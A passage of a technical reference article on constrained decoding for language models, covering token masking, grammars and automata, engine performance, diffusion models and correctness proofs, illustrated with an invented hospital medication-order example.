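# Constrained decoding and structured output from language models in safety-critical applications

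## How language models write, and what it means to constrain them

Constrained decoding is a way of generating text from a language model in which a stated rule limits what the model may write at each step. The rule can describe a data format, the grammar of a programming language or, in more recent work, the space in which a robot may move. Developers use the method mainly to get structured output, which has a fixed format that another program can process without a person reading it first. The method is also called "structured decoding" or "guided decoding", as BentoML and Red Hat note in *Structured Decoding in vLLM*, a guest post on the blog of the open-source engine vLLM.

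### From scores to text

A language model writes in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, and it draws them from a fixed vocabulary. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, put the usual size of a vocabulary at ten thousand tokens or more; GPT-2, the small model they used for their tests, has 50,257. At each step the model processes the whole text so far, including the user's request, and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A single logit means little, since only the differences between logits matter. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

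$$p(v \mid w) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}}$$

Here *w* is the text so far, *V* the vocabulary and *z<sub>v</sub>* the logit of token *v*. A token whose logit is 1.1 higher than another's is about three times as probable, because *e*<sup>1.1</sup> is close to 3. The software that runs the model then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It appends the token to the text and starts the next step. Generation ends when the software picks a special token that marks the end of the output.

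The probability of a complete output *y*, given a request *x*, is therefore a product of single steps, a formula that Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, take as their starting point:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Language models have to work step by step in practice because no program can score every possible sequence. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible sequences of twenty tokens. However, Hokamp and Liu observe that the best choice at one step may lead to a worse output overall. Any method that intervenes in single steps also has this problem.

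### Three ways to get machine-readable output

An invented example will serve here and in later sections. A hospital uses a language model to turn a clinician's dictated instruction into an order for the pharmacy's software. The order is an object in JSON, a common text notation for data, and has the fields "drug", "dose" and "unit". The unit must be "mg" (milligrams) or "mcg" (micrograms, of which a thousand make a milligram). If the clinician dictates "fentanyl, fifty micrograms", the correct order is:

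```
{"drug": "fentanyl", "dose": 50, "unit": "mcg"}
```

The simplest way to get such an order is to ask for it in the prompt, perhaps with a sample. This often works, but a prompt only shifts probabilities, so malformed text remains possible. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2027) gives a typical example, in which a model asked for a city, a number of days and a temperature unit returns an object with the right content but omits the quotation marks around the field names and adds a stray comma at the end. A parser, the program that reads the notation, rejects it. Training makes such errors less common but does not eliminate them. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that an older model, gpt-4-0613, matched complex formats in fewer than 40% of the company's test cases, while a newer model with special training reached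 93%. Even 93% is low for software that calls a model repeatedly. If failures were independent, a chain of ten such calls would finish without a format error less than half the time (0.93<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.48).

A developer can also check each finished output and request a new one whenever the check fails. This needs no access to the model's inner workings. If a share *q* of outputs passes, the developer needs 1/*q* independent attempts on average, but the number has no upper limit. An input that produces one failed output may well produce another.

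Constrained decoding applies the rule while the model is writing, rather than checking the finished output. Before the model chooses each token, the software works out which tokens the rule still allows and excludes the rest. In OpenAI's test, this increased how often the newer model's output matched the required schema from 93% to 100%.

### Masking and rescaling

The list of allowed and forbidden tokens at one step is the mask. Let *m(v)* be 1 if the rule allows token *v* after the text *w*, and 0 if it does not. The software multiplies each probability by its mask value and divides by what remains, so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

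$$\tilde{p}(v \mid w) = \frac{m(v)\, p(v \mid w)}{\sum_{u \in V} m(u)\, p(u \mid w)}$$

Many engines instead apply the mask to the logits, before the softmax. They must set the forbidden logits to minus infinity rather than zero, because a token with a logit of zero still has a positive probability.

In the hospital example, suppose the model has written the order up to the unit's opening quotation mark, and each candidate is a single token. The probabilities below are invented too.

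| Next token | Model's probability | Mask | After masking and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| micrograms | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| mcg | 0.15 | 1 | 0.75 |
| ug | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| mg | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 |
| all others | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The two allowed tokens had a combined probability of 0.20, so rescaling multiplies each probability by five and leaves their ratio at three to one. Under greedy decoding, the mask blocks the model's first choice, "micrograms", which would have stopped the pharmacy's software. The most probable allowed token is the correct one, so the hospital gets the right order. Under sampling, the mask raises the chance of a thousandfold overdose from one in twenty to one in four. The software accepts the overdose in both cases, and the chance rises because the mask eliminates the four in five orders that the software would have rejected, so that it now accepts every order.

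Checking and retrying would give the same 75 to 25 split, after five attempts on average, because the attempts differ only in the unit. The two methods give different results once a rule excludes tokens at several places. The problem here is the rule, which treats "micrograms", the right answer in the wrong spelling, exactly like a wrong answer. A small converter that rewrote "micrograms" and "ug" as "mcg" after free generation would have produced the correct order 90% of the time. Moving the model's probability onto the allowed spelling before the mask applies also helps. Commercial providers do this. OpenAI trained its model on complicated formats in addition to constraining it, and Anthropic, according to its *Structured outputs*, automatically adds an instruction that explains the expected format to the model.

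### Notations for the rule

Software can only enforce a rule that someone has written in a precise notation. The simplest of the common ones is the regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. The pattern `mg|mcg` matches exactly two strings. In *Structured outputs in vLLM* (2025), Red Hat gives a pattern for dates:

```
\d{4}-\d{2}-\d{2}
```

The regular expression `[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}` describes four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits. It matches 2026-12-05, but also 2026-99-99, which is not a valid date. Regular expressions can express sequence, alternatives and repetition. In their strict form they cannot count without limit, so no regular expression can match all strings of balanced brackets, however deeply nested, and reject all others.

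A context-free grammar can, because its rules may refer to themselves. Bhat and colleagues use a small grammar for sums with brackets, where N stands for a number:

```
E → A | A + E        A → N | ( E )
```

A context-free grammar can define an expression as an item, or an item plus another expression, and an item as a number or an expression in brackets. Because an expression can contain another expression, brackets can nest to any depth, and every one must close. OpenAI said it chose grammars because a JSON object can contain further objects of the same kind, and an approach based on regular expressions may fail to match the brackets. Context-free grammars cannot require a program to declare each variable before using it, because that would mean storing an open-ended list of names and checking later names against it.

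JSON Schema is a notation made for JSON data. A schema for the hospital order fits on a few lines:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"drug": {"type": "string"}, "dose": {"type": "number"},
                "unit": {"enum": ["mg", "mcg"]}},
 "required": ["drug", "dose", "unit"], "additionalProperties": false}
```

The word "enum" introduces a list of permitted values. JSON Schema can also set a minimum and maximum for a number or require a string to match a regular expression, although providers support only part of JSON Schema. Software for constrained decoding typically translates the schema into a grammar or a set of patterns and uses that to derive the masks. The schema above is strict enough about form for the pharmacy's software, but it still accepts an order for –4 mg of a drug named "asdf".

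### Form, meaning and physical effect

Rules on form concern only the text, such as whether the brackets close, whether a required field is present, or whether the unit is one of two allowed strings. A correct program can determine with certainty whether the text follows such a rule.

Rules on meaning concern what the text refers to. For example, the drug must be on the hospital's list of medicines, and the dose must be in the usual range for that drug and patient. A program can check these rules only against reference data, so the check is only as reliable as the data. Rules on physical effects concern what happens once a machine acts on the output, such as whether an infusion pump keeps the drug's concentration in the patient's blood below a harmful level, or whether a robot arm hits something on its next movement. Checking these rules requires a prediction, usually from a dynamics model,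 which is a function that predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. The prediction can be wrong even when the checking program is correct.

Developers often enforce a rule about meaning by restating it as a rule about form. For example, OpenAI's announcement contains a schema for database queries that lists the permitted column names, so the model cannot invent a column. The mask checks only text, so the rule works only while the list matches the database. If someone renames a column without updating the schema, the constraint will force the model to use the old name, which no longer exists.

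### Why the kind of error matters

A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people, or seriously damage property or the environment. In such a system, the two main kinds of output error have very different consequences. A parse failure is detected right away. For example, a pharmacy's software rejects an order it can't parse, and a program retries or a nurse types the order in by hand. This causes a delay, which can itself be dangerous in an emergency. A silent error passes every automatic check but is still wrong, such as an order for 50 mg of fentanyl instead of 50 mcg, and it goes through unless a person or a further safeguard catches it.

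Willard and Louf's own demonstration shows how a constraint can make an error harder to notice. They asked a small version of GPT-2 for Noam Chomsky's year of birth. Without a constraint, the model rambled about 1895 and a place near Paris that does not seem to exist. When a pattern restricted its output to the years 1900 to 1999, it answered 1952. The correct year is 1928. A reader has several reasons to distrust the rambling answer, but the constrained one looks right because it is a plausible year in the expected place. The demonstration was about format, and present-day models would get this question right, but the effect of the constraint on the kind of error does not depend on the model's age.

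Silent errors can also spread. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step work with language models, describes how early mistakes in unverified steps carry into later ones without triggering any correction. Similarly, a wrong unit in an order could pass into a dosing record and then into the next order based on that record.

Google's *Structured outputs* advises developers to prepare for outputs that comply with the schema but are semantically incorrect, and OpenAI warned at launch that a model may still make mistakes inside the values. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) counts an answer as a success only if it is both valid and correct. This measure is more useful for a safety-critical system than validity alone, because constrained decoding drives parse failures towards zero whether or not the values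 are right. A hospital that had treated malformed orders as a sign that its model was performing poorly would lose that sign once it adopted constrained decoding.

### From translation to commercial interfaces

The idea is older than the current generation of models. In machine translation, Hokamp and Liu enforced lexical constraints, which are words or phrases that must appear in the output, such as a client's preferred terminology. In their English–German test, a simulated user supplied up to three missing words in each of three rounds, and the score for overlap with a reference translation rose from 18.4 to 43.9. Part of that gain was automatic, because the supplied words came from the reference. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026) shows that Hokamp and Liu's algorithm tends to place the easier words first and leave the harder ones to the end.

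Research on code generation shifted from requiring certain words to forbidding certain tokens. In *PICARD*, Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021) had models translate questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries, and rejected inadmissible tokens at every step. Synchromesh, a framework described in *On the Effectiveness of Pretrained Models for API Learning* (2022), combined well-chosen examples with "Constrained Semantic Decoding" to make generated programs more reliable. In July 2023, Willard and Louf presented the method behind Outlines, an open-source library that does much of the masking work in advance, so that masking adds little computation during generation. OpenAI added schema enforcement to its commercial interface on 6 August 2024 and credited Outlines as one of its inspirations. Its earlier "JSON mode" had aimed to produce valid JSON but did not enforce a particular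 schema. Anthropic released a public beta of structured outputs on 14 November 2025 (*Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025) and made the feature generally available in February 2026. In April 2026, *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) described constrained decoding as the dominant approach to structured output.

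In late 2026 the large providers all document structured output. According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the company offers it for models from GPT-4o onwards. In October 2026 users of the OpenAI Developer Community forum were discussing it for a GPT-6 model, including a fault that occasionally added an extra message to the response. Anthropic lists models from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.1 and offers the feature through its own platform, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* covers the same enforcement for tool calls, the messages a model sends to trigger other software. Google provides schema-based output for its Gemini models and, according to AWS's *Structured output*, Amazon's cloud service Bedrock provides it for open-weight models too. Organisations that run models on their own machines can use vLLM, which accepts lists of choices, regular expressions,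 grammars and JSON Schema.

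## How the allowed next tokens are computed

To build a mask, the software checks, for every token in the vocabulary, whether the text so far plus that token can still be extended into an output that the rule accepts. Text that can be extended this way is called a viable prefix. For example, `{"drug": "fent` is a viable prefix of a medication order, although a pharmacy program would reject it as it stands. If the software tested for finished outputs instead, it would forbid every token at the first step, because no single token is a complete order. *GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports finding this flaw in an early design of an engine for database queries.

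The obvious method is to append each candidate token to the text and run a matching program on the whole result. With GPT-2's vocabulary, this takes 50,257 runs per generated token, and each run gets longer as the text grows. The Guidance library worked this way in 2023, according to Willard and Louf. Arjmandi timed a system from the same year and found that its delay grew by about 1.2 milliseconds with every token written, so the delay before the thousandth token would exceed a second. Computing the allowed tokens in advance for every possible text is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens yields more than 30 trillion three-token sequences.

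Different texts can leave a rule in the same state. For example, whether the model has written "mg" or "mcg" in the unit field, only the closing quotation mark may follow. An engine therefore needs to track only the state, not the text, and the number of states depends on the size of the rule.

### From a regular expression to a table

A finite automaton makes these situations explicit. It has a finite set of states, including a start state, and transitions that each lead from one state to another on a particular character. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a text if the text's characters lead from the start state to an accepting state. Standard algorithms turn any regular expression into such an automaton.

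In the hospital example, once the model has written the unit's opening quotation mark, the rest of the field must match `(mg|mcg)"`. Five states are enough to check this. State 0 is the start, and "m" leads from it to state 1. From state 1, "c" leads to state 2 and "g" leads to state 3. From state 2, "g" also leads to state 3. A quotation mark then leads from state 3 to state 4, which is the accepting state.

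The automaton works on characters, but the model writes tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has only seven: `m`, `mc`, `g`, `cg`, `g"`, `"` and `ug`. For each state and each token, the software follows the token's characters through the automaton. If a character has no transition, it discards the token for that state. Otherwise it notes where the token ends up:

| State | Unit so far | `m` | `mc` | `g` | `cg` | `g"` | `"` | `ug` |
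|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 1 | 2 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | m | – | – | 3 | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| 2 | mc | – | – | 3 | – | 4 | – | – |
| 3 | mg or mcg | – | – | – | – | – | 4 | – |

Each row is a finished mask. At the start, the model may choose only `m` or `mc`. If it picks `mc`, the engine moves to state 2, whose row allows `g` and `g"`. Choosing `g"` completes the unit and closes the field in one step. The model can also reach "mcg" through `m` and `cg`, because different token sequences can spell the same string. In state 4, the field is complete and the engine applies the rule for the rest of the order.

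One refinement matters for larger rules. An automaton may contain states from which no path leads to an accepting state, and a token that ends in such a state takes the output into a dead end. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) therefore defines the allowed tokens through the live states, those from which some path to acceptance remains:

$$V_{\text{allowed}}(q) = \{\, v \in V : \delta^*(q, v) \in Q_{\text{live}} \,\}$$

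Here *δ\*(q, v)* is the state that the automaton reaches from state *q* after all the characters of token *v*.

Willard and Louf introduced this table from states to tokens in 2023. Their software fills it once, before generation starts, and then needs one lookup per step. Each lookup takes about the same time regardless of output length or vocabulary size. Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and the five tokens "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, only "A" is forbidden. After ".2", the tokens "." and ".2" are also forbidden, because the number already has a decimal point.

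### Why nesting needs a stack

The hospital's order is flat, so a finite automaton can handle it. If an order could contain a follow-up order, which could contain another, and so on, the model would have to close exactly as many braces as it had opened. An automaton with 100 states cannot keep track of this, because among 101 depths at least two must share a state. The engine would then apply the same masks at both depths from there on, although one needs more closing braces.

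A pushdown automaton keeps track of open brackets with a stack, a list on which it can add or remove items only at the top. Each opening bracket goes on the stack. A closing bracket is allowed only if it matches the bracket on top, which the automaton then removes. After the text `{"doses": [50, 75`, the stack holds `{` with `[` on top, so the model may write `]` but not `}`. Once the model has written `]`, only `{` is left on the stack, and the model may write `}`.

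With a stack, a simple table no longer suffices. The automaton still has finitely many states, but the stack can hold any number of items, and whether a token is allowed may depend on them. Engines for grammars differ mainly in how much of this checking they do before generation.

### Tokens that do not line up with grammar symbols

A second difficulty is that grammars for programming languages and data formats describe how symbols such as numbers, names, keywords and brackets combine, not how characters form those symbols. A program called a lexer first groups the characters into symbols, and the parser, usually a pushdown automaton, then checks their order. The lexer normally takes the longest match, so it treats `12` as one number rather than two.

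A model's tokens come from the statistics of text and don't follow the boundaries between symbols. Bhat and colleagues point out that one token may hold a whole symbol, such as `true`, part of one, such as `tru`, or several, such as `}]`. Willard and Louf give an example from Python. After the text `def f`, an ordinary lexer would identify a function named "f", but the next token may be `oo(`, which changes the name to "foo" and opens the argument list.

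The engine has to treat the last symbol as possibly unfinished and work out, for each candidate token, which symbols it could complete and which it could begin. Allowing only tokens that match a single symbol would be simpler, but it would block many valid outputs because database names, for example, are rarely single tokens.

### GreatGramma: a table in advance and a short check

Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, propose an algorithm called GreatGramma for computing the allowed next tokens. Bhat and colleagues have since proved it correct under stated assumptions, and they illustrate it with a grammar for sums in brackets. The grammar's symbols are N (a number), the plus sign and the two brackets, and the parser ignores spaces. The vocabulary has nine tokens: `1`, `2`, `12`, `+`, `(`, `)`, a space, `1+` and `)+`.

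Suppose the model has written `1`. Another digit could follow, so the lexer has not yet passed anything to the parser, which is still waiting for a value and has an empty stack. If the model now writes `+`, the number ends and the lexer passes on N, with the plus sign to come next. The token `+` therefore stands for the symbol sequence "N +". The token `2` only lengthens the number, so it stands for "N". In general, GreatGramma records the symbols that a token completes, followed by one symbol that the lexer could produce next. It doesn't need to look further ahead, because a space can separate any two symbols in such a grammar, so the lexer can produce any sequence after that point.

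GreatGramma computes these sequences before generation, for every token and every state of the lexer. It then sorts them for every state of the parser. If the parser can process a sequence with an empty stack, it can do so with any stack, since it only ever touches the top items, and the tokens behind that sequence are always allowed. If the sequence fails even when the software leaves the stack out of account, no stack can rescue it. Only the remaining sequences need a check during generation. For the state after `1`, the sorting comes out like this:

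| Token | Symbol sequence | Decided in advance | After `1` | After `(1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1`, `2`, `12` | N | always allowed | allowed | allowed |
| `+`, `1+` | N + | always allowed | allowed | allowed |
| space | N, space | always allowed | allowed | allowed |
| `(` | N ( | always forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| `)` | N ) | depends on the stack | forbidden | allowed |
| `)+` | N ) + | depends on the stack | forbidden | allowed |

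The last two columns differ only in the stack. After `(1`, the stack holds an opening bracket that `)` can remove, whereas after `1` there is nothing to remove. Seven of the nine tokens need no work at this point. The saving is larger with a real vocabulary, because thousands of tokens stand for the same few sequences. The engine tests each sequence once, then uses the table in reverse to find all its tokens.

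Park and colleagues compared GreatGramma with two other tools, Outlines and SynCode, on simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python, with vocabularies of 32,000 to about 152,000 tokens. They made each tool reproduce five handwritten programs per grammar, so all three computed masks for the same texts.

| Tool | Preparation | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 2–5 s | 3.2–15.2 s |
| SynCode | 556–3,268 s | 47–71 ms |
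| GreatGramma | 25–261 s | 5–32 ms |

SynCode's per-token times exclude Go, where it masked tokens incorrectly. Outlines did little preparation for full grammars and tested every token during generation. For a 200-token program, this would take more than ten minutes, compared with one to six seconds with GreatGramma. Preparation of up to four minutes is acceptable for a programming language, whose grammar stays the same for years, but too long for a service that receives a new schema with every request.

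### XGrammar and llguidance

XGrammar, an open-source engine, also sorts tokens in advance, but it runs its pushdown automaton directly on characters, so it needs no separate lexer. For each state, it stores which tokens are always allowed, which are always forbidden and which depend on the context. Usually only a few tokens depend on the context, and only these need a check at each step. In Park and colleagues' comparison, XGrammar could not compile the Java grammar, and on Python and Go it crashed or looped endlessly during generation.

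XGrammar's original design assumed that the grammar would be known well in advance. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *XGrammar-2* why this no longer holds. An AI agent may have dozens or hundreds of tools, each with its own schema, and the selection can change from one request to the next. Compiling one large grammar for all of them delays the first token of the answer.

XGrammar-2 avoids most of that work. It computes the masks for a state only when generation first reaches it, so it skips states that never occur. The exceptions are the few masks that take longest to compute, which it prepares while the model is still processing the prompt. It also reuses masks for parts that different grammars share. If two tools both take a date, the second can reuse the first's date masks. It lets the model write free text until a marker with a tool's name appears, then applies that tool's schema.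 Li and colleagues report that XGrammar-2 compiles grammars more than six times as fast as earlier engines.

The engine llguidance, from the developers of Guidance, goes further and computes most masks as they are needed. This is fast enough because it stores the vocabulary in a trie, a tree that groups tokens by shared beginnings. In the seven-token example, `m` and `mc` lie on one branch, and `g` and `g"` on another. At the start of the unit field, the engine checks the character "g", which is not allowed there, and skips the whole branch. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one rejected character can rule out thousands of tokens.

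Arjmandi's engine GRID combines such a tree with stored masks and groups the context-dependent tokens that must always be allowed or rejected together. In a test with database queries, this reduced the number of checks per step from about 25,000 to about 150.

Published speeds should be interpreted carefully because most come from the makers of competing engines, who choose the grammars. In July 2026, Arjmandi reported a median of 3.6 to 6.7 microseconds per token for GRID, a lower median than llguidance's, although llguidance had the steadiest times among the slowest one per cent of steps. *WGRAMMAR* (2025) reports compiling 175 times faster than XGrammar. Its engine builds rules from simple operators such as "if–else" and "do–while", which take constant time to track and need no stack.

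These differences now hardly matter for most users. If a model takes 10 milliseconds to compute the scores for one token, a mask that takes 5 microseconds adds 0.05%. Even a mask that takes a millisecond can add no delay if the CPU computes it while the GPU runs the model. Arjmandi measured a 1.5% increase in time per token with GRID running inside vLLM and 32 concurrent requests.

Designers of systems with hard deadlines have to look at the slowest steps. In Arjmandi's test, an unfamiliar schema slowed the other requests on the same machine by about 34% for two thirds of a second, because preparing its masks competed with the model for the processor and memory. If a hospital handles dosing orders and office work on one server, a new office form could delay the dosing orders. Loading all schemas before the service starts would avoid this.

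### Same language, different cost

How a developer writes a grammar also affects speed, even when it doesn't change the output. Alpay and Senturk proved in *Attention Meets Reachability* (March 2026) that two grammars that describe the same set of strings always give the same masks, because a mask depends only on which texts can still become valid. But computing those masks can take far more work with one grammar than with the other.

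Their first example is the set of strings with some number of a's followed by equally many b's. A compact grammar needs a single rule name, and ε stands for the empty string:

```
S → a S b | ε
```

The second grammar takes a detour through another rule that does the same thing:

```
S → a A b | ε        A → a A b | ε
```

A standard translation into a pushdown automaton gives the compact version 8 states and the other version 15. An engine that goes through all states at every step therefore does nearly twice as much work on the larger automaton to produce the same masks.

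Their second example concerns all strings of a's and b's. One grammar builds a string letter by letter, the other by joining two shorter strings:

```
S → a S | b S | ε
S → S S | a | b
```

(The second grammar needs a small addition to cover the empty string.) With the first grammar, every string has exactly one derivation, and the engine does a constant amount of work per letter. With the second, a ten-letter string has 4,862 derivations, which differ in how the letters are grouped. An engine that tracks all of them has to add *t*(*t* – 1)/2 alternatives at letter *t*, which comes to 499,500 at the thousandth letter and about 167 million over the whole thousand-letter string. The extra work doesn't change the mask, because the rule permits every letter at every position.

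These proofs are about growth, and Alpay and Senturk's lower bound applies only to engines that preserve every derivation. An engine that just checks whether a text is viable can do less work. Developers can avoid the slower version by defining a list of orders as one order followed by a list, rather than as a list followed by a list. The slower version is easy to miss in testing because the delay grows with the square of the length and is small in short examples.

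### Models that do not write from left to right

All these methods assume that the model writes one token after another. Diffusion language models instead start with a row of blanks, predict all positions at once, keep some of the predictions and repeat the process for the rest. The probabilities for each position don't depend on the tokens chosen for other positions in the same round.

Ordinary masking fails when a model picks several tokens independently in the same round. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. The mask allows a dot in either position, because ".1" and "1." are both valid, but if the model picks a dot for both positions in the same round, the result is "..", which is not a number.

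Their algorithm looks at all positions together. At each round it draws a complete sequence *x* from the model's predictions, restricted to the set *C* of sequences that a finite automaton accepts:

$$p(x \mid C) \propto \Big(\prod_i p_i(x_i)\Big) \cdot \mathbb{1}[x \in C]$$

The last factor is 1 for an accepted sequence and 0 for any other. Listing all sequences would take far too long, so the algorithm uses the automaton to work backwards from the end. For every position and state, it computes the total probability of the completions that the automaton would accept. It then draws the tokens, weighting each choice by that probability.

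An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the model gives the dot a probability of 0.6 in the first position and 0.7 in the second, with the digit 1 taking the rest. Only the digit may follow a dot, so a first dot has a weight of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Anything may follow a digit, so a first digit has a weight of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 lowers the dot's probability in the first position from 60% to 31%. Left-to-right masking does not correct for later tokens, so it would leave the probability at 60%.

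The sampling is exact within each round but not for the model's whole output, which is produced over many rounds. Dang and Ermon consider exact sampling of the whole output intractable. In their test on 200 function-calling tasks, running the algorithm one position at a time more than doubled the running time. Repeatedly splitting the sequence in half, so that the GPU can process the parts in parallel, cut the extra time to 4%.

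Diffusion models gain a lot from such constraints because they often get the format wrong. On one set of function-calling tasks, Dream-7B answered 63.9% correctly when the calls had to be in JSON, but only 22.4% when they had to be in Python's notation. The constraint raised these figures to 71.5% and 69.7%. Evidently the model could usually identify the right call but often failed to write it in the required format.

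The method works only with finite automata, so it cannot handle unlimited nesting. Some rules without nesting also require automata that are too large. For small Sudoku puzzles, Dang and Ermon enforced only the layout and the given digits, since an automaton that enforced the row, column and box rules would have been exponentially larger. For database queries, they used an automaton that can accept the same text along several paths. The method gives extra weight to texts with more paths, so the output remains valid but the sampling is only approximate. Earlier methods for full grammars draw candidates and reject the bad ones, which may take any number of attempts.

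Other diffusion models refine a continuous representation and turn it into text only at the end. For these, *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) uses an automaton in a similar way. It combines the model's probabilities for each position with the automaton's transitions, and the product of the resulting matrices gives the probability that a text drawn at that moment would match the pattern. If the pattern matches only "cat" and "cut", this is the probability of drawing one of those two words.

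A more radical simplification is to give up free text. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that only chooses among answers a developer has listed in advance. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, says that Jev gives all its answers in parallel within 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 3 seconds or more for leading language models. Jev does not assemble JSON token by token, and it cannot return a value of the wrong type.

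Goedecke (2026), in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*, suggests doing something similar with ordinary models by putting the beginning of the JSON answer in the input and letting the model generate a single token, with a mask that allows only the listed choices. He expects this to give most of Jev's speed. Tahir (2026), in *Build your own decision model*, tried it with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, and a mask that allows only the letters A to E. This needs no automaton or stack, because there is only one step and one mask.

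Almeida also says that Jev "can't hallucinate", but Goedecke objects that it can still pick the wrong item from the list, such as "red" as the colour of the sky. TypeSafe attaches a probability to each answer and says it trained Jev to make these probabilities match how often the answers are right. Tahir warns against reading an ordinary model's token probabilities this way, because without such training they probably reflect how likely the next token is, not how likely the answer is to be right. Rescaling after a mask inflates them further, as it did for "mcg" in the unit field.

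## What the guarantee of valid output covers

A mask guarantees valid output only under certain conditions, which Bhat and colleagues state exactly. Let *L* be the set of texts that the rule accepts, and text(*w*) the characters that a token sequence *w* spells. The condition for a viable prefix *w* is then a formula, in which *u* is any further sequence of tokens, possibly an empty one:

$$\text{viable}(w) \iff \exists\, u \in V^{*} :\ \text{text}(wu) \in L$$

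A mask is sound if every token it allows after a viable prefix leads to another viable prefix. It is complete if it allows every token that does so. The end marker needs its own condition, because a viable text may be unfinished. The mask should allow the marker exactly when text(*w*) is in *L*.

Soundness and the end condition are enough to rule out invalid output. Generation starts from the empty text, which is viable if the rule accepts any text. A sound mask keeps the text viable at every step, and the model can end the text only when it belongs to *L*. So every output that the model ends itself is valid. This argument doesn't use completeness, so an engine that produces only valid output can still block correct answers.

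Suppose an unsound mask allows `ug` at the start of the hospital's unit field. Neither permitted unit begins with "u", so the next mask forbids every token and generation cannot continue. If the end condition fails, the model may stop after `{"drug": "fentanyl", "dose": 5`, and the pharmacy's software rejects the fragment. Both errors are easy to notice. But if an incomplete mask forbids the tokens `mc` and `cg`, the model can spell only "mg". Every order then goes out in milligrams and matches the schema, so the engine would get a perfect score on a test that counts valid outputs.

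SynCode was incomplete in practice on the Go grammar, where it blocked valid tokens. Park and colleagues suspect that it misjudges some tokens because it looks ahead only a fixed number of grammar symbols. The crashes and endless loops they saw in XGrammar are less dangerous in one respect, because nobody can mistake them for an answer.

The paper's own tool, GreatGramma, has a similar limit. Its lexer always takes the longest match, so it reads the two closing brackets in the Java type `List<List<T>>` as the operator `>>`, which is not allowed there. To write this type, the model would have to put a space between the brackets. The test didn't show this because its simplified Java grammar left out such types.

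### A machine-checked proof and the bug it exposed

Testing a handful of programs cannot show that a mask is right for every possible text, so Bhat and colleagues rewrote GreatGramma's mask computation in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They proved that, after any viable prefix, the program allows exactly the tokens that keep the prefix viable, and allows the end marker exactly when the text is in *L*. To their knowledge, this is the first machine-checked proof of its kind to cover the whole path from tokens to grammar.

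While working on the proof, Bhat and colleagues discovered a bug in the published algorithm. The algorithm allowed the end marker in the lexer's start state so that the model could produce an empty text. However, some automata return to their start state in the middle of a symbol. For example, the pattern `(ab)*a` describes any number of "ab" pairs followed by a final "a". After the text "ab", its automaton is back in the start state, so the algorithm allowed the model to stop there, although "ab" does not match the pattern. Bhat and colleagues fixed this by adding a separate start state that the lexer cannot return to in the middle of a symbol.

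The bug remained even though Park and colleagues had kept the design to 900 lines of code and tested it heavily. Other methods rely on conventional mathematical arguments. For example, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) proves that the parser stacks that can accept a given token form a regular language. A finite automaton can therefore sort the stacks into classes and look up a prepared mask for each one.

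The Lean theorem assumes that the lexer does not recognise an empty symbol, that every single character is also a token, and that neither the lexer nor the parser contains dead ends. Its most restrictive assumption is that the language has a universal separator, a whitespace character that ends any symbol and has no effect on the parser. GreatGramma's short lookahead depends on this separator. Without one, the numbers 1 and 2 would merge into 12.

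Bhat and colleagues proved that a simple JSON-like language meets all these assumptions, with the line break as separator. They warn that Python and YAML may not meet them. In both languages, indentation determines which block a line belongs to, so inserting whitespace can change the meaning. A mask for Python may still be correct, but this theorem doesn't prove that it is.

The proof also takes the lexer and parser as given. It doesn't cover the step that turns a JSON schema into a grammar, so if the translator dropped the list of permitted units, the theorem would still hold but the model could output a unit the hospital doesn't permit. The authors wrote the Lean program for clarity, and one of its searches takes exponential time. Anyone who replaces that search with faster code has to prove the new version correct too.

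### Running out of tokens

A sound mask guarantees that a valid ending always exists, but the model may not reach it before hitting the service's limit on tokens per output. The output is then cut off, even though the mask allowed every token.

Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, illustrate this with a language of balanced brackets followed by an "x". Valid texts include `x`, `()x` and `(())x`. An ordinary mask always allows another opening bracket before the "x", so the model could keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. Their method, distance-guided decoding, also keeps track of how many tokens the shortest valid ending would take:

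| Text so far | Shortest ending | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | `x` | 1 |
| `(` | `)x` | 2 |
| `((` | `))x` | 3 |
| `(((` | `)))x` | 4 |

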